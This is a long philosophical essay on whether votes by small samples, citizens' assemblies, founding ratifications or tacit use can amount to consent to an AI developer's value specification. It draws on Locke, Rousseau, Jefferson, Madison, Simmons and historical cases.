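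Her case also undermines Locke's permission to form a community without asking everyone else. He grants it because the agreement "injures not the freedom of the rest". That is true when 10,000 people form a chess federation, since everyone else goes on as before. But if a billion people adopt an AI system and insurers start to use it, the system can turn down a claim from someone who never adopted it, as happened to her. She can fairly object to an agreement among strangers that changes how third parties treat her.

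Locke's claim that a body must move one way is true of a country deciding whether to go to war, but an AI system can follow one person's preferences about tone, politics or religion without imposing them on anyone else. OpenAI's Model Spec already lets users change many defaults, and a majority doesn't need to decide such matters. Other rules do have to be the same for everybody. A rule against helping to make biological weapons is of little use if people can opt out of it, since the danger is to others. Locke's argument is strongest for rules like this, although people could also defend them on the grounds that they prevent harm, without claiming that anyone had consented to them.

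Even where a group needs a single decision, the majority doesn't have to make it. The group can follow an elected council, a two-thirds vote or the toss of a coin. Locke's comparison with force doesn't help, because a larger number of people may have the power to make a smaller number obey without having the right to. He needs a further reason for thinking that members who never discussed how to decide had agreed to a bare majority.

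The group of 1,000 might be a body whose majority can bind at least the members it outvotes. The best-known argument for this is in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes says that someone who voluntarily enters an assembly to choose a ruler thereby agrees to accept the majority's choice, so he breaks his own agreement if he protests afterwards. This is plausible when everyone understands entry that way, as in poker, where a player who joins a hand can't take back her stake when she loses.

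Taking part is less plausibly an agreement to accept the result when someone was invited to give an opinion, or voted no because voting was her only chance to stop the draft. The organisers could settle the matter by stating in the invitation that participants agree to accept the result. The outvoted voter would then be bound by her own promise to accept it. Of the four people who did not approve, she is the only one this could cover.

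Hobbes has another argument for why the majority binds people who never entered the assembly. In *Of Common-Wealth* he writes that such a person must submit to the majority or remain in a state of war, in which anyone may destroy him without injustice. This threat may give him an excellent reason to submit, but the argument doesn't depend on his agreement, and consent theorists since Locke have mostly wanted a better basis for obligation than a threat.

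### Rousseau on the outvoted citizen

In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argues that majority rule rests on an earlier unanimous agreement. He asks how a hundred people who want a master could have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. In the chapter *Voting*, he concludes that the social compact is the only law that needs everyone's consent. People who oppose it do not invalidate it, but they are not included in it and become "foreigners among citizens". He adds that once the state exists, living there counts as consent, but this claim about tacit consent needs its own defence.

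Rousseau holds that the majority binds everyone once the compact is made, and he wants to explain how an outvoted citizen can still be free. In his view, a citizen votes on whether a proposed law fits the general will, not on whether she likes it. The general will is the will that all citizens share as members of the community, and the count shows whether the law fits it. If she loses, she learns that she was mistaken about the general will. Since the general will is also hers, the law gives her what she really wanted, and she would have got something contrary to her own will if her side had won.

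Mathematics can support part of this argument. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter has a better than even chance of being right, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each of 1,000 voters has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. An outvoted voter who accepted these assumptions would have good reason to change her mind.

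The assumptions are demanding, though. If each voter in a large group has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority is almost certainly wrong. The voters are also not independent if they all get their information from the AI system that drafted the text, because one misleading explanation could lead hundreds of them to the same mistake. The question must also have a right answer. Rousseau had in mind citizens of one state with a common interest, and he warned that liberty is no longer possible when the majority stops expressing the general will. It is hard to say what shared will a billion users in different countries have about, for example, how an AI system should discuss religion.

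Voters who are asked "Do you approve of this document?" are not being asked Rousseau's question. A Catholic and an atheist may each answer according to whether the rules suit them, and the total then shows how many people the document suits. Even if the ballot were well worded, learning from the result that I was wrong would not be the same as agreeing. A patient who refuses an operation may later discover that her surgeon was right to recommend it, but that doesn't turn her refusal into consent.

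Rousseau's rule for setting the threshold is that the graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, although urgent decisions may need a majority of only one vote. He gives no figures, but the values of a system that a billion people use are presumably a grave matter, so a developer following him could not assume that 80 percent was enough. The developer would also find it hard to justify a lower threshold on grounds of urgency if it had set the launch date itself.

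Some modern theorists defend majority rule without claiming that the outvoted have consented. In the democratic account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making the law. The outvoted voter had one vote out of 1,000, like every other voter, but the user who wasn't asked had no vote. If she was treated as an equal at all, it was because she might have been drawn in the lottery that chose the voters.

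### Assemblies chosen by lottery

Several recent proposals would give assemblies of randomly chosen people a say in how companies develop AI. In Fortune (2023), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global assembly that would run alongside local ones. They cited the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which convened four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, as a precedent.

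The latest version is about the speed of AI development. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead, since a small meal is better than none. Similarly, a lab that would prefer a shared slowdown may race because it doubts its rivals will slow down. Labs need assurance that the others will slow down too, which requires a way to verify what each lab is doing and a witness every side believes. Independent evaluators could do the checking, but evaluators engaged by the labs and using the labs' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

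Such an assembly would need the trust of the labs and governments to do this job, but not everyone's consent. They could bind themselves to follow its advice. A company also does not usually need the public's permission to build something more slowly.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) describes a three-stage process for writing a document of values, which is closer to the running case. AI platforms would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce an interim draft within months. Smaller numbers of people would then discuss it online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", and compares the force of the final document to that of the Universal Declaration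 of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations. A document of that kind can influence everyone without proof that everyone agreed to it.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a smaller body with more immediate power, a representative council of 100 people from across the United States. Members would train for three months in how AI works and how developers write constitutions for it, then serve two-year terms. They would choose three AI constitutions from drafts by AI labs and research organisations, and from public submissions with at least 100,000 signatures. A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse the drafts but not choose among them. Companies that wanted federal contracts requiring such a constitution would have to train a model on one of the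 three. Later councils could keep, amend or replace these constitutions.

The federal government may decide what it buys, just as a school may choose its textbooks. It could therefore let Frazier's council of 100 citizens make that choice, even if the council doesn't speak for every user. Labs could decline to meet the council's standard and forgo the contracts. But Frazier expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the council's influence well beyond government. A hospital in Kenya might end up using a model trained on a constitution that 100 Americans had chosen. The government's right to choose its own suppliers would not give those Americans any authority over the hospital's patients.

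### Why resembling people is not enough

Supporters of citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery have a serious case that these bodies can speak for everyone. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* explains that a lottery gives each person a roughly equal chance of selection and produces a small version of the population, whose members then get the time, information and resources to deliberate well. Members have not had to raise campaign money or please a party. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, adds that members should look for common ground that a supermajority can support. Elected legislators also make laws for people who voted against them, and they usually resemble the public much less than an assembly's members do.

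A larger assembly might not decide differently. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that assemblies of 1,000 and of 10,000 people tend to agree on the same thing, so selecting people by lottery saves time. If a billion people would give the same answer as 1,000, asking the rest can seem unnecessary.

Yet a person can resemble someone perfectly without having any right to act for her. If identical twins have agreed on every important question since childhood and one needs an operation, the other still can't sign the consent form for her. The twin's opinion would matter a great deal if the patient were unconscious, but while she is awake the decision is hers. The 1,000 voters resemble the billion users far less closely than the twins resemble each other.

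An equal chance of being selected doesn't amount to consent either. If the developer draws 1,000 people from its billion users, each user has a one in a million chance of being asked, and non-users have none. If a surgeon chose one patient from the waiting room by lot and let her decide for all of them, each would have had an equal chance of being chosen, but the surgeon would still be operating on the others without their consent. Tang similarly notes, in the same transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that most people would never be invited to a global assembly and would need other ways to take part.

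Randomly selected bodies can have real authority, as juries do, but a jury gets its authority from the court that convenes it. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* describes a randomly selected Irish assembly that matched the population in age, gender and geography. It met over several months in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising abortion, subject to limits on the length of pregnancy. The recommendation did not change the law. The question went to a referendum in 2018, and 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The other 34 percent were outvoted under a constitution that already applied to them and included a procedure for amending it. In both cases an institution already had the power to decide, and the lottery chose who would exercise that power or advise on its use. No institution has a comparable power over all the users of a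 global AI system.

### What the sample says about those who would refuse

A developer who cites the poll as evidence that about 800 million of a billion users would vote yes must also accept it as evidence that many would vote no. The 80 percent result has a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points, which is 1.96 times the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000). This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 77.5 to 82.5 percent, which implies that between 175 million and 225 million users would vote no if asked.

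A bigger sample would give the developer a more precise estimate of how many people would refuse permission, but it would not reduce their number. With 100,000 voters and the same 80 percent approval, the interval would narrow to between 197.5 million and 202.5 million people.

The average also doesn't show where the people who refuse live. Suppose that 100 million of the billion users live in one region, where only 30 percent approve, while 85.6 percent approve everywhere else. The worldwide figure is still 80 percent, but 70 million of the roughly 200 million who refuse live in one region that will probably be outvoted again next time. For a similar reason, Landemore suggests reporting the results of a global consultation by region. She contrasts a Western emphasis on individual privacy with the greater concern in Africa and India for development and control over their own data.

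After three months of training, the members of Frazier's council would know far more about AI than the public they came from, so their votes would show, at best, what that public might think after the same training, not what it thinks now. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes such assemblies as "lossy representations" of the public, borrowing a computer science term for compressed copies that lose some of the original. Organisers therefore have to choose between a sample that still resembles the public and one that has had time to study the question.

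### How Indigenous peoples consent as groups

Groups may also be able to consent. International standards on Indigenous rights already ask states to seek the consent of whole peoples. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires states to consult a people in good faith, through its own representative institutions, to obtain its free, prior and informed consent to laws and projects that affect it. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people, prior if the state seeks it before the decision, and informed if the people understands what is planned.

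States disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The Declaration forbids relocation without consent. For mines and other projects, it tells states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which some governments read as a duty only to seek it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), holding that Suriname must obtain the Saramaka's consent, according to their customs and traditions, to large projects with a major impact on their territory. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forests of Suriname, and the court applied to them the standards it uses for Indigenous peoples.

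The Saramaka can consent collectively to a mine on their territory partly because they hold that territory in common. They were also organised as a people, with clans, leaders and customary rules, long before anyone asked for permission to log or mine there. A member who opposes the decision can argue against it within those institutions. But her people's approval doesn't give a doctor permission to operate on her, because her body is not common property.

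The practice is harder to apply when people disagree about which institution represents them. In Canada, the company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along its route. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en opposed the pipeline, arguing that they held authority over their traditional territory and that the elected councils governed only the reserves. The dispute led to protests and rail blockades across the country in early 2020. The company could not have settled which authority could consent by polling 1,000 residents.

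The billion users of an AI system have no such authorities. They did not exist as a group before the product did, they have no customs for making decisions together, and most of what the system affects, such as a user's private conversations or a non-user's insurance claim, belongs to individuals. Some users do belong to peoples with working institutions, and a developer could ask those institutions for permission to train a model on recordings of their language, or to use the system in schools they run. It would have to ask beforehand, accept a refusal and approach each people separately, because the Saramaka cannot consent for the Wet'suwet'en, just as the 800 cannot consent for the outvoted voter.

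## People left out of a founding vote and people born later

Some people approved the United States Constitution, and it came to apply to the whole country, including people born long afterwards. Its supporters asked part of the population to accept or reject a finished draft, and put it into effect before everyone had agreed. A developer who wants the votes of 1,000 people to count for a billion users and their children would be trying something similar with a far smaller share of the people concerned.

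### Who ratified the United States Constitution

In 1787, delegates met in Philadelphia with instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the 13 states. Any change to the Articles needed the consent of every state, but the delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once special conventions in nine states had ratified it. New Hampshire became the ninth on 21 June 1788, according to *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a student note in the Texas Law Review.

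Article VII, which contains the nine-state rule, established the Constitution only "between the States so ratifying the Same". The other four stayed outside until they agreed. Virginia and New York ratified within weeks, but North Carolina's first convention declined to, and the state joined only in November 1789. Rhode Island's voters rejected the text by 2,714 to 238 in a direct vote in March 1788, which many supporters boycotted. A Rhode Island convention finally ratified by 34 votes to 32 in May 1790, days after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. Rhode Island's choice was hardly free, but the other states still needed its agreement to bring it under the Constitution.

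Article VII of the US Constitution required approval from nine of the 13 states, or about 69 percent, but those nine states' approval did not bind the other four. A developer that copied Article VII would deploy its system only in places whose own people had approved the specification, even if the specification had 80 percent approval overall.

In each state, a majority of the convention decided for everyone. Most white adult men could vote for delegates, according to *Constitution, Ratification of*, and some historians cite this to support the claim that "the people" adopted the Constitution. Macmillan's *Who Are “the People”?* estimates that property requirements under the states' ordinary rules probably kept a quarter to a half of adult white men from voting. But Amar points out in *The Revolution and the Constitution* (2026) that eight of the 13 states relaxed or dropped these requirements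 for the ratification vote. In New York, every free adult male citizen could take part.

Far fewer people voted than could have. By a rough 1913 estimate, about 160,000 people voted for delegates, at most a quarter of adult white men, and about 100,000 of them favoured the Constitution. The first census counted about 3.9 million people in 1790, so about 4 percent of the population voted and fewer than 3 percent approved. Even so, the share who voted was about 40,000 times as large as it would be if 1,000 people voted on behalf of a billion users.

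Amar calls the breadth of the founding vote unprecedented, while *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* calls the process democratically illegitimate. Both can be right, because a vote can include more people than any before it and still exclude most people. Women, enslaved people and Native Americans had almost no part in the founding vote. Yet the Constitution required states to return people who escaped from slavery, and it barred Congress from banning the foreign slave trade before 1808. No number of free men could consent to those clauses on behalf of the people they enslaved. The non-user has a similar objection, though the wrong done to her, if any, is far smaller.

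The approval of those who did vote was also open to doubt. In Pennsylvania, legislators received the text the day after the delegates signed it. When opponents stayed away to block a vote on calling a ratifying convention, a constable dragged two of them into the chamber for a quorum. One legislator guessed that fewer than one Pennsylvanian in twenty had read the document. Two delegates in Philadelphia, George Mason and Edmund Randolph, had wanted the states to propose changes for a second national convention to consider, but voters could only accept or reject the whole text, as is also true of the 1,000 voters in the running case.

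### Why parents cannot promise for their children

Even if every adult in 1788 had voted yes, all of those voters would now be dead. In section 116 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that a father must keep his own promises but cannot bind his children by them. A grown son is as free as his father was, so the father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, this part of Locke's theory especially interested the American revolutionaries. It suited them because they were rejecting a king their ancestors had obeyed.

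Locke lets a father leave his son land on the condition that its owner belongs to a certain political community, so a son who wants the land must join. But the son binds himself by accepting the inheritance, which he could refuse.

In 1870 the American abolitionist Lysander Spooner used a similar argument against the Constitution. He wrote in *No Treason, Vol. VI* that it could have authority only as a contract, and that it was at most a contract between people who had lived eighty years earlier, only a small portion of whom were consulted. He read the preamble's phrase about securing liberty for "our Posterity" as a hope, like that of a man who builds a house for himself and his descendants. The man hopes they'll enjoy it but has no power to make them live there.

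A guardian for people not yet born could presumably make only the decisions that cannot wait, since even a parent's authority ends when the child grows up. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can object on behalf of people born later but does not agree to anything in their name. A guardian might reasonably accept a value specification that later adults could easily change, but she would exceed her authority by accepting one they could not.

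The simplest solution would be for each generation to choose again, but Hume argues in *Of the Original Contract* that this is hard. If one generation left all at once and the next arrived, as with silkworms or butterflies, the newcomers could agree on their own government without regard to their ancestors. But people die and are born every hour, so a new generation can never assemble and choose. Hume concludes that newcomers need to conform to the established constitution for the sake of stability. This is a fairly good reason to obey, but it doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

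### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson tries to solve this problem with arithmetic. He starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and live off its produce but do not own it outright. He argues that a landowner has no natural right to leave debts on his land after he dies, since he could otherwise spend several generations' income in his own lifetime. A society has no more rights than its members have together, he argues, so a whole generation has no right to leave such debts either.

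To work out how long a generation's decisions last, he first imagines people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he then proposes that a commitment lasts until half of the adults who made it have died. Using a French table of 23,994 deaths, he describes a stable population with 348,417 people over 21 and calculates that half of them would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this up to 19 years, after which, he says, a constitution or law expires and anyone who still enforces it acts by force and not by right.

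The term would be longer today. In a stable population where everyone lived to exactly 80, half of those over 21 would die within 29.5 years. But Jefferson's calculation assumes that every adult agreed at the start. If only 80 percent had approved, the approvers would lose their majority once 37.5 percent of the original adults had died, which would take about 14 years on his figures.

Someone who turned 21 the day after the vote would have a more basic objection. She would live under the decision for almost 19 years without having agreed to it. Jefferson thinks she is bound because a majority of adults chose it, but he assumes that a majority can bind someone who never accepted majority rule.

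### How Madison and Burke replied

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison holds, as Rousseau did, that majority rule rests on an earlier agreement by every member. He argues that without tacit assent, newcomers would not be bound even for 19 years, and society would need either their express agreement to majority rule or a new unanimous vote on every law whenever someone came of age. He therefore infers assent wherever people do not positively dissent. His answer depends on the case for tacit consent, and a critic could instead conclude that most people have not consented to their laws.

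His practical objections are harder to dismiss. If every law expired on a fixed date, property rights would lapse with the laws that created them, and people would fight over whether to restore them. Land would lose value as the date approached. A country could also be left without a government if its people failed to agree on a new one in time.

Madison also argues that the living inherit more than the earth in its natural state. They inherit roads, farms and institutions that the dead improved, and he thinks they owe something in return. Borrowing to defeat an invasion, for example, benefits people born decades later. He requires that the debts the dead leave to the living not exceed the benefits they pass on. This argument rests on benefits received, so it could give people born later an obligation without showing that they had agreed to one.

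Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, rejected the idea that each generation starts afresh. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. This partnership is more like a family estate than an ordinary business partnership. The estate's present holders may live on it but may not ruin it for their heirs. A business partnership needs every partner's agreement, which the dead and the unborn cannot give.

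Burke's view constrains founders as well as rebels. If the living hold their institutions in trust, they must not leave their descendants an arrangement that nobody can undo. Burke also defends inherited institutions on the grounds that many generations have tested and adjusted them, so a developer that published its value specification last year can't claim the same support.

### Whether a power to amend renews consent

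In the same letter, Jefferson rejected the common reply that people accept a constitution if they could change it and choose not to. He wrote that the people cannot assemble themselves, that their representation is unequal, and that factions and bribery get in the way of repeal. A law that expires needs fresh support to continue, so it cannot survive just because its opponents fail to organise. In a later letter to Samuel Kercheval, he proposed a compromise in which the constitution would provide for its own revision at set intervals, again of about 19 years.

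The US Constitution's amendment procedure supports his worry. Article V normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three quarters of the states to ratify it. Ratification therefore takes at least 75 legislative chambers in 38 states, according to *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism*. Thirteen states can block a change that the rest of the country wants. The latest amendment was ratified in 1992, and *Amendment* notes that its text was already two centuries old. The absence of amendments since then doesn't show that people approve of the Constitution, because it could equally mean that they have stopped trying to change it.

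New York comes closer to Jefferson's proposal by asking its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017, more than four in five of those who voted on the question said no. That vote is much better evidence of acceptance than silence, and it gave people who had come of age since the previous vote a chance to take part.

Even when a constitution is easy to amend, people hold the power to amend it only as a group. A New Yorker who wanted a constitutional convention in 2017 could not have one, because most voters disagreed. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers* therefore makes a different claim, that a constitution that began undemocratically can still become legitimate if people today have a real route to remaking it. That is a plausible condition for democratic legitimacy, but meeting it does not mean that outvoted people have consented.

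### The founding paradox

The founders wrote both the amendment procedure itself and the rule for ratifying it. The Philadelphia delegates put the nine-state rule in the same document that the nine states were to approve. The rule had no legal force until those states approved the document, and nine states would not have been enough under the old rule. A procedure that makes decisions legitimate cannot have become legitimate by that same procedure, a problem political theorists call the founding paradox.

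In the running case, the developer might say that its specification is legitimate because a majority of 1,000 randomly chosen people approved it. We can ask who decided to use a lottery, a group of 1,000 and a bare majority. If the developer decided, the procedure has no more authority than the developer already had. If people decided in an earlier vote, we can ask the same questions about that vote, so sooner or later somebody has to use a procedure that no one has approved.

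People could unanimously agree to accept majority decisions, and that first agreement would need no prior rule for binding dissenters because there would be none. But they would still have to know who belongs to the group, and they cannot settle this by voting without first deciding who may vote. Limiting the group to users gives non-users no say, while including everyone the system affects brings in people who have never heard of it and people not yet born.

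Every state faces the same paradox, so it isn't an objection specific to AI companies. Some founding procedures are also clearly better than others. A vote that includes women is better than one that excludes them, even if no earlier vote authorised either. But the developer cannot cite the ratification procedure as the source of its authority to set up that procedure. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the political theorist Jon Elster, reaches a similar view about AI constitutions. It calls this the bootstrapping problem and asks designers to be honest about who is designing the process, by what mandate and with what accountability.

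### Why old values can outlast a revised text

A value specification seems to have an advantage over a national constitution, since a developer can rewrite it and retrain the model within months. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude used short rules drawn partly from the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. By 2026 the company had replaced it with the current, much longer text, well within the 19 years after which Jefferson thought a constitution should expire.

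Yet replacing the text does not undo all the effects of the old one. Claude helps produce the training data for later models, so one version's values can influence the next version's. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the company cannot stop other people from running the old version. Schools and insurers may have built their procedures around the system's earlier judgements. Someone who voted for the old text could die, and decisions that follow from her vote could still affect people who were children when she cast it.

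The developer also holds the power to revise a specification, so users who dislike it can only ask the company to change it, whereas citizens can campaign for a constitutional amendment under a public procedure. A service's users also change much faster than a country's population. If a service doubles its users in the year after a vote, half of them will have joined since the vote, even if everyone who approved the specification is still alive.

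### Recording disagreement in the text

Beltoft and colleagues propose a way of writing specifications that would make later revision easier. Their example is a publicly governed AI model for Denmark. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a joint committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. The committee would mark each provision in one of the following ways:

- **Settled**, if discussion ends without serious objection.
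- **Contested**, if a disagreement about values survives informed discussion and divides social groups. The text then includes the minority's version alongside the main one, with equal standing.
- **Underdetermined**, if the text deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because different countries' laws conflict.

The outvoted voter would gain something from this. People born later could read her objection, see why the text says what it does, and adopt her version without drafting it themselves. Her recorded refusal would still not be consent, but the proposal also lets the model follow the minority's version where that version applies. If the model treated her according to terms she had accepted, it would no longer need her consent to the majority's. This would not work for rules that have to be the same for everyone. It would also not help a person who objects alone, because the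 committee grants contested status only to disagreements held by a group.

The researchers tested the process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee were developers, assumed to be honest, and the rest were citizens chosen by lottery. In each of 100 rounds, citizens proposed 20 provisions, and the committee voted on whether to admit them. Honest members correctly judged whether a provision was harmful 85 percent of the time, while bad actors voted for harmful provisions 95 percent of the time. A run passed if at least 90 percent of the provisions in the final text were harmless.

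When bad actors tried to insert harmful provisions, the process still succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs when up to 55 percent of citizens were bad actors. This is because, at that level, bad actors hold about 14 of the 25 citizen seats, so a harmful proposal gets about 19 of the 50 votes on average. If every citizen were a bad actor, it would get about 27 or 28 votes and usually pass. When bad actors instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the process tolerated up to 80 percent bad actors, although many good proposals got stuck in the queue. A backlog of 465 items built up even when everyone was honest.

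These results concern the quality of the text under the researchers' assumptions and provide little evidence about legitimacy. When at least three quarters of citizens acted badly, the typical share of harmless provisions was 58 percent if developers held half the seats, and almost 100 percent if they held three quarters or all of them. Because a committee with no citizens can score almost perfectly, the score cannot show whether the public has authorised anything. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that adding developers reduces citizens' power.

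The simulation also labels every provision harmful or harmless in advance, whereas real voters often disagree about which provisions are harmful. A fifth of newly settled provisions become "core", and nobody in the simulation can challenge them again. The researchers note that a real process might allow core provisions to be reviewed. A real process would need to allow this, because a person born later has no more reason to accept a permanent rule from a committee than from Jefferson's landowner.

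### Whether voting again repairs consent

A developer could instead repeat the vote at fixed intervals. This would let approvers change their minds and would bring in people who had grown up since the last vote. But it would not reach everyone. If the developer asked a new group of 1,000 people every year, it would take a million years to ask a billion people once.

Suppose the developer asked all its users every year and 80 percent approved each time. If people's answers from one year to the next were unrelated, only about a third of them would have approved in all of the first five votes, but more than 99.9 percent would have approved at least once. The developer would be wrong to conclude from the second figure that practically everyone had consented, because a person who approved the first version and rejected the fifth has not consented to the fifth. In reality, many of the same people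 would probably refuse every time, and the majority would outvote them each time.

What happens after a rejection matters more than how often people vote. If the old specification stays in force until a majority repeals it, the developer benefits whenever voters are divided or tired. If it expires, the developer needs new approval, as Jefferson wanted. But expiry could also leave the kind of gap Madison feared in government, since hospitals and public offices may depend on the system and cannot wait months for an agreed text. The developer could name a fallback in advance, such as the previous version with its most disputed features switched off. Earlier voters would have to choose that fallback too, so it should be limited and temporary.

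An AI version of Beran's procedure would ask users one by one, which comes closer to real consent. A service could ask a young user for her consent when she reaches adulthood, and let her refuse without losing her school records or access to public services. Her answer would then be her own, but it might be less independent than Jefferson's description of each generation as independent of the last would suggest, because the system may have helped to teach her.

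## Tacit consent through silence, residence and use

States rarely ask people for their consent when they come of age, and AI developers rarely ask users for theirs. Locke thought that most people consent tacitly, by owning or using any part of a country. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he counts landowners, people who rent a room for a week and people who travel freely on the highway, and says that being inside the country's borders is in effect enough.

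Locke's explanation is that the people who founded the state put their land under its government, so anyone who later uses that land must accept that government too. He compares such a person to a guest who stays with another family and follows the rules of the house without joining the family. The comparison suits travellers better than natives, who can't escape the rules by going home.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains why Locke could not easily do without this argument. The classic consent theorists held that a government is legitimate only if all its citizens have an obligation to it, and that obligations come from consent. One refusal would therefore make the government illegitimate, and even the people who had consented would owe it nothing. These theorists could have said that a government is legitimate over some citizens and not others, but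 Simmons knows of none who did. If living in a country counts as consent, then everyone has consented and the problem does not arise.

If living in a country counts as consenting to its government, as Locke held, then people who live under tyrannies have consented to them too. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that consent doesn't explain political obligation in Locke's theory, and that people are obliged to obey because of the quality of their government. Simmons disagrees. He imagines making two promises to a friend, one to help him commit a murder and one to give him half a year's income. Only the second creates an obligation, but it does so because he promised, not because giving money away is innocent. Locke can likewise say that consent is necessary for political obligation but is not enough when the government is a tyranny. This makes Locke's theory consistent, but it doesn't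 show that travelling on a country's highway is a way of consenting to its government.

### When silence expresses consent

Simmons holds that tacit consent is real consent, and that "tacit" describes only how a person gives it. In his example, the chairman of a board, Jones, announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance will be mandatory, then asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members give him a right to move the meeting, which he did not have before, and take on an obligation to attend.

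The members' silence counts as consent only under certain conditions. It must be clear that the situation calls for consent, and the members must be aware of this. A member who has fallen asleep, or who didn't hear the chairman, has not consented. The members must also have a reasonable period in which to object, and they must know how to do so. On a board this can be informal, since everybody knows that a raised hand will do. They must also know when the period ends, so that nobody is taken to have agreed while she thinks she still has time to decide. If any of these conditions isn't met, a member's silence may just mean that she misunderstood what was going on.

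Simmons adds that objecting must be reasonably easy. If board members could object only by turning a perfect back handspring, Jones, the chairman, could conclude nothing from their staying in their seats. Finally, objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences. Silence would not be consent if Jones were also the local magistrate and always dismissed and imprisoned people who objected. But a member who keeps quiet because she is nervous, or afraid that Jones won't give her a lift to the station, has still consented. Simmons admits that he can't draw a sharp line between these minor pressures and extremely harmful consequences.

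The last condition is the most debatable, because one could say that a frightened member consents but is not bound by her consent. Simmons thinks either description is acceptable, since she has no obligation either way. He insists on the conditions as a whole because they preserve the appeal of consent theory, which is that nobody comes under a political obligation unknowingly or against her will.

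### Acts that only imply consent

Locke's traveller may have no idea that walking along a road means anything. Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent, by which a person expresses an intention to consent, with acts that "imply consent" in some looser sense. He describes three such senses:

- The act may show that the person would have consented if someone had asked her.
- It may make refusal irrational, as when someone lectures her friends on why only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government.
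- It may give her the same duties that consent would have given her. A person who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, even if she never agreed to.

If Locke's "enjoyments" create duties at all, Simmons places them in the third group. Any such duty would come from fairness or gratitude for benefits received, and that separate argument needs its own defence.

He also separates consent from approval. When we say that a woman "consents" to her government, we may mean that she has a favourable attitude towards it, but attitudes do not change anyone's rights. A spy can consent to a government he intends to betray, just as people can make promises they don't intend to keep. On this view, a user who loves an AI system and recommends it to her friends has not given its developer permission for anything, though she has given the developer good reason to expect that she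 would say yes if asked.

### Staying in a country

Plato's *Crito* contains a better version of the argument from residence. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any Athenian who comes of age and dislikes the city's laws may take his property and go wherever he likes, and that anyone who stays after seeing how the city works has undertaken to obey. Unlike Locke's traveller, this young Athenian faces a definite choice and has been told that staying counts as agreeing to obey.

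The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that a modern state could offer the same choice. He argued that a deliberate choice to stay is still voluntary even if emigrating would be unpleasant. Simmons agrees that a formal procedure could make the choice clear and set a deadline, but he doubts that it could make refusal easy enough or keep its consequences mild enough. This worry goes back to Hume, who compared living in a country to being on a ship after being carried aboard asleep. A state could pay for poor people to emigrate, but they would still have to leave their homes, families and friends.

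A user may be able to switch to a rival product, but the non-user in the running case has no product to give up. Like the person in Locke's broadest example, she is merely present in a place where the system has effects. To escape them, she would have to find out which insurers use the system and move to one that does not, if any remain. The person born later will start out in the same position, though Locke would not count that person's childhood as consent, because he holds that a child is a subject of no government until she reaches the age of discretion.

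### Using the system and accepting its terms

A user who was never asked for consent still acts by opening the system every day. American courts often treat continued use of a website or app as "implicit consent" to its terms, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). The European Union's data protection law, by contrast, requires consent to be informed, specific and unambiguous, so it cannot be inferred from inaction.

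The American rule may be a sensible way to settle contract disputes, but as an account of consent it resembles Locke's claim that travelling on a highway gives tacit consent to the government. A user who was never asked knows that she is using a product, but not that a value specification exists. She therefore cannot know that anyone takes her use as agreement to it, so Simmons's first condition is not met.

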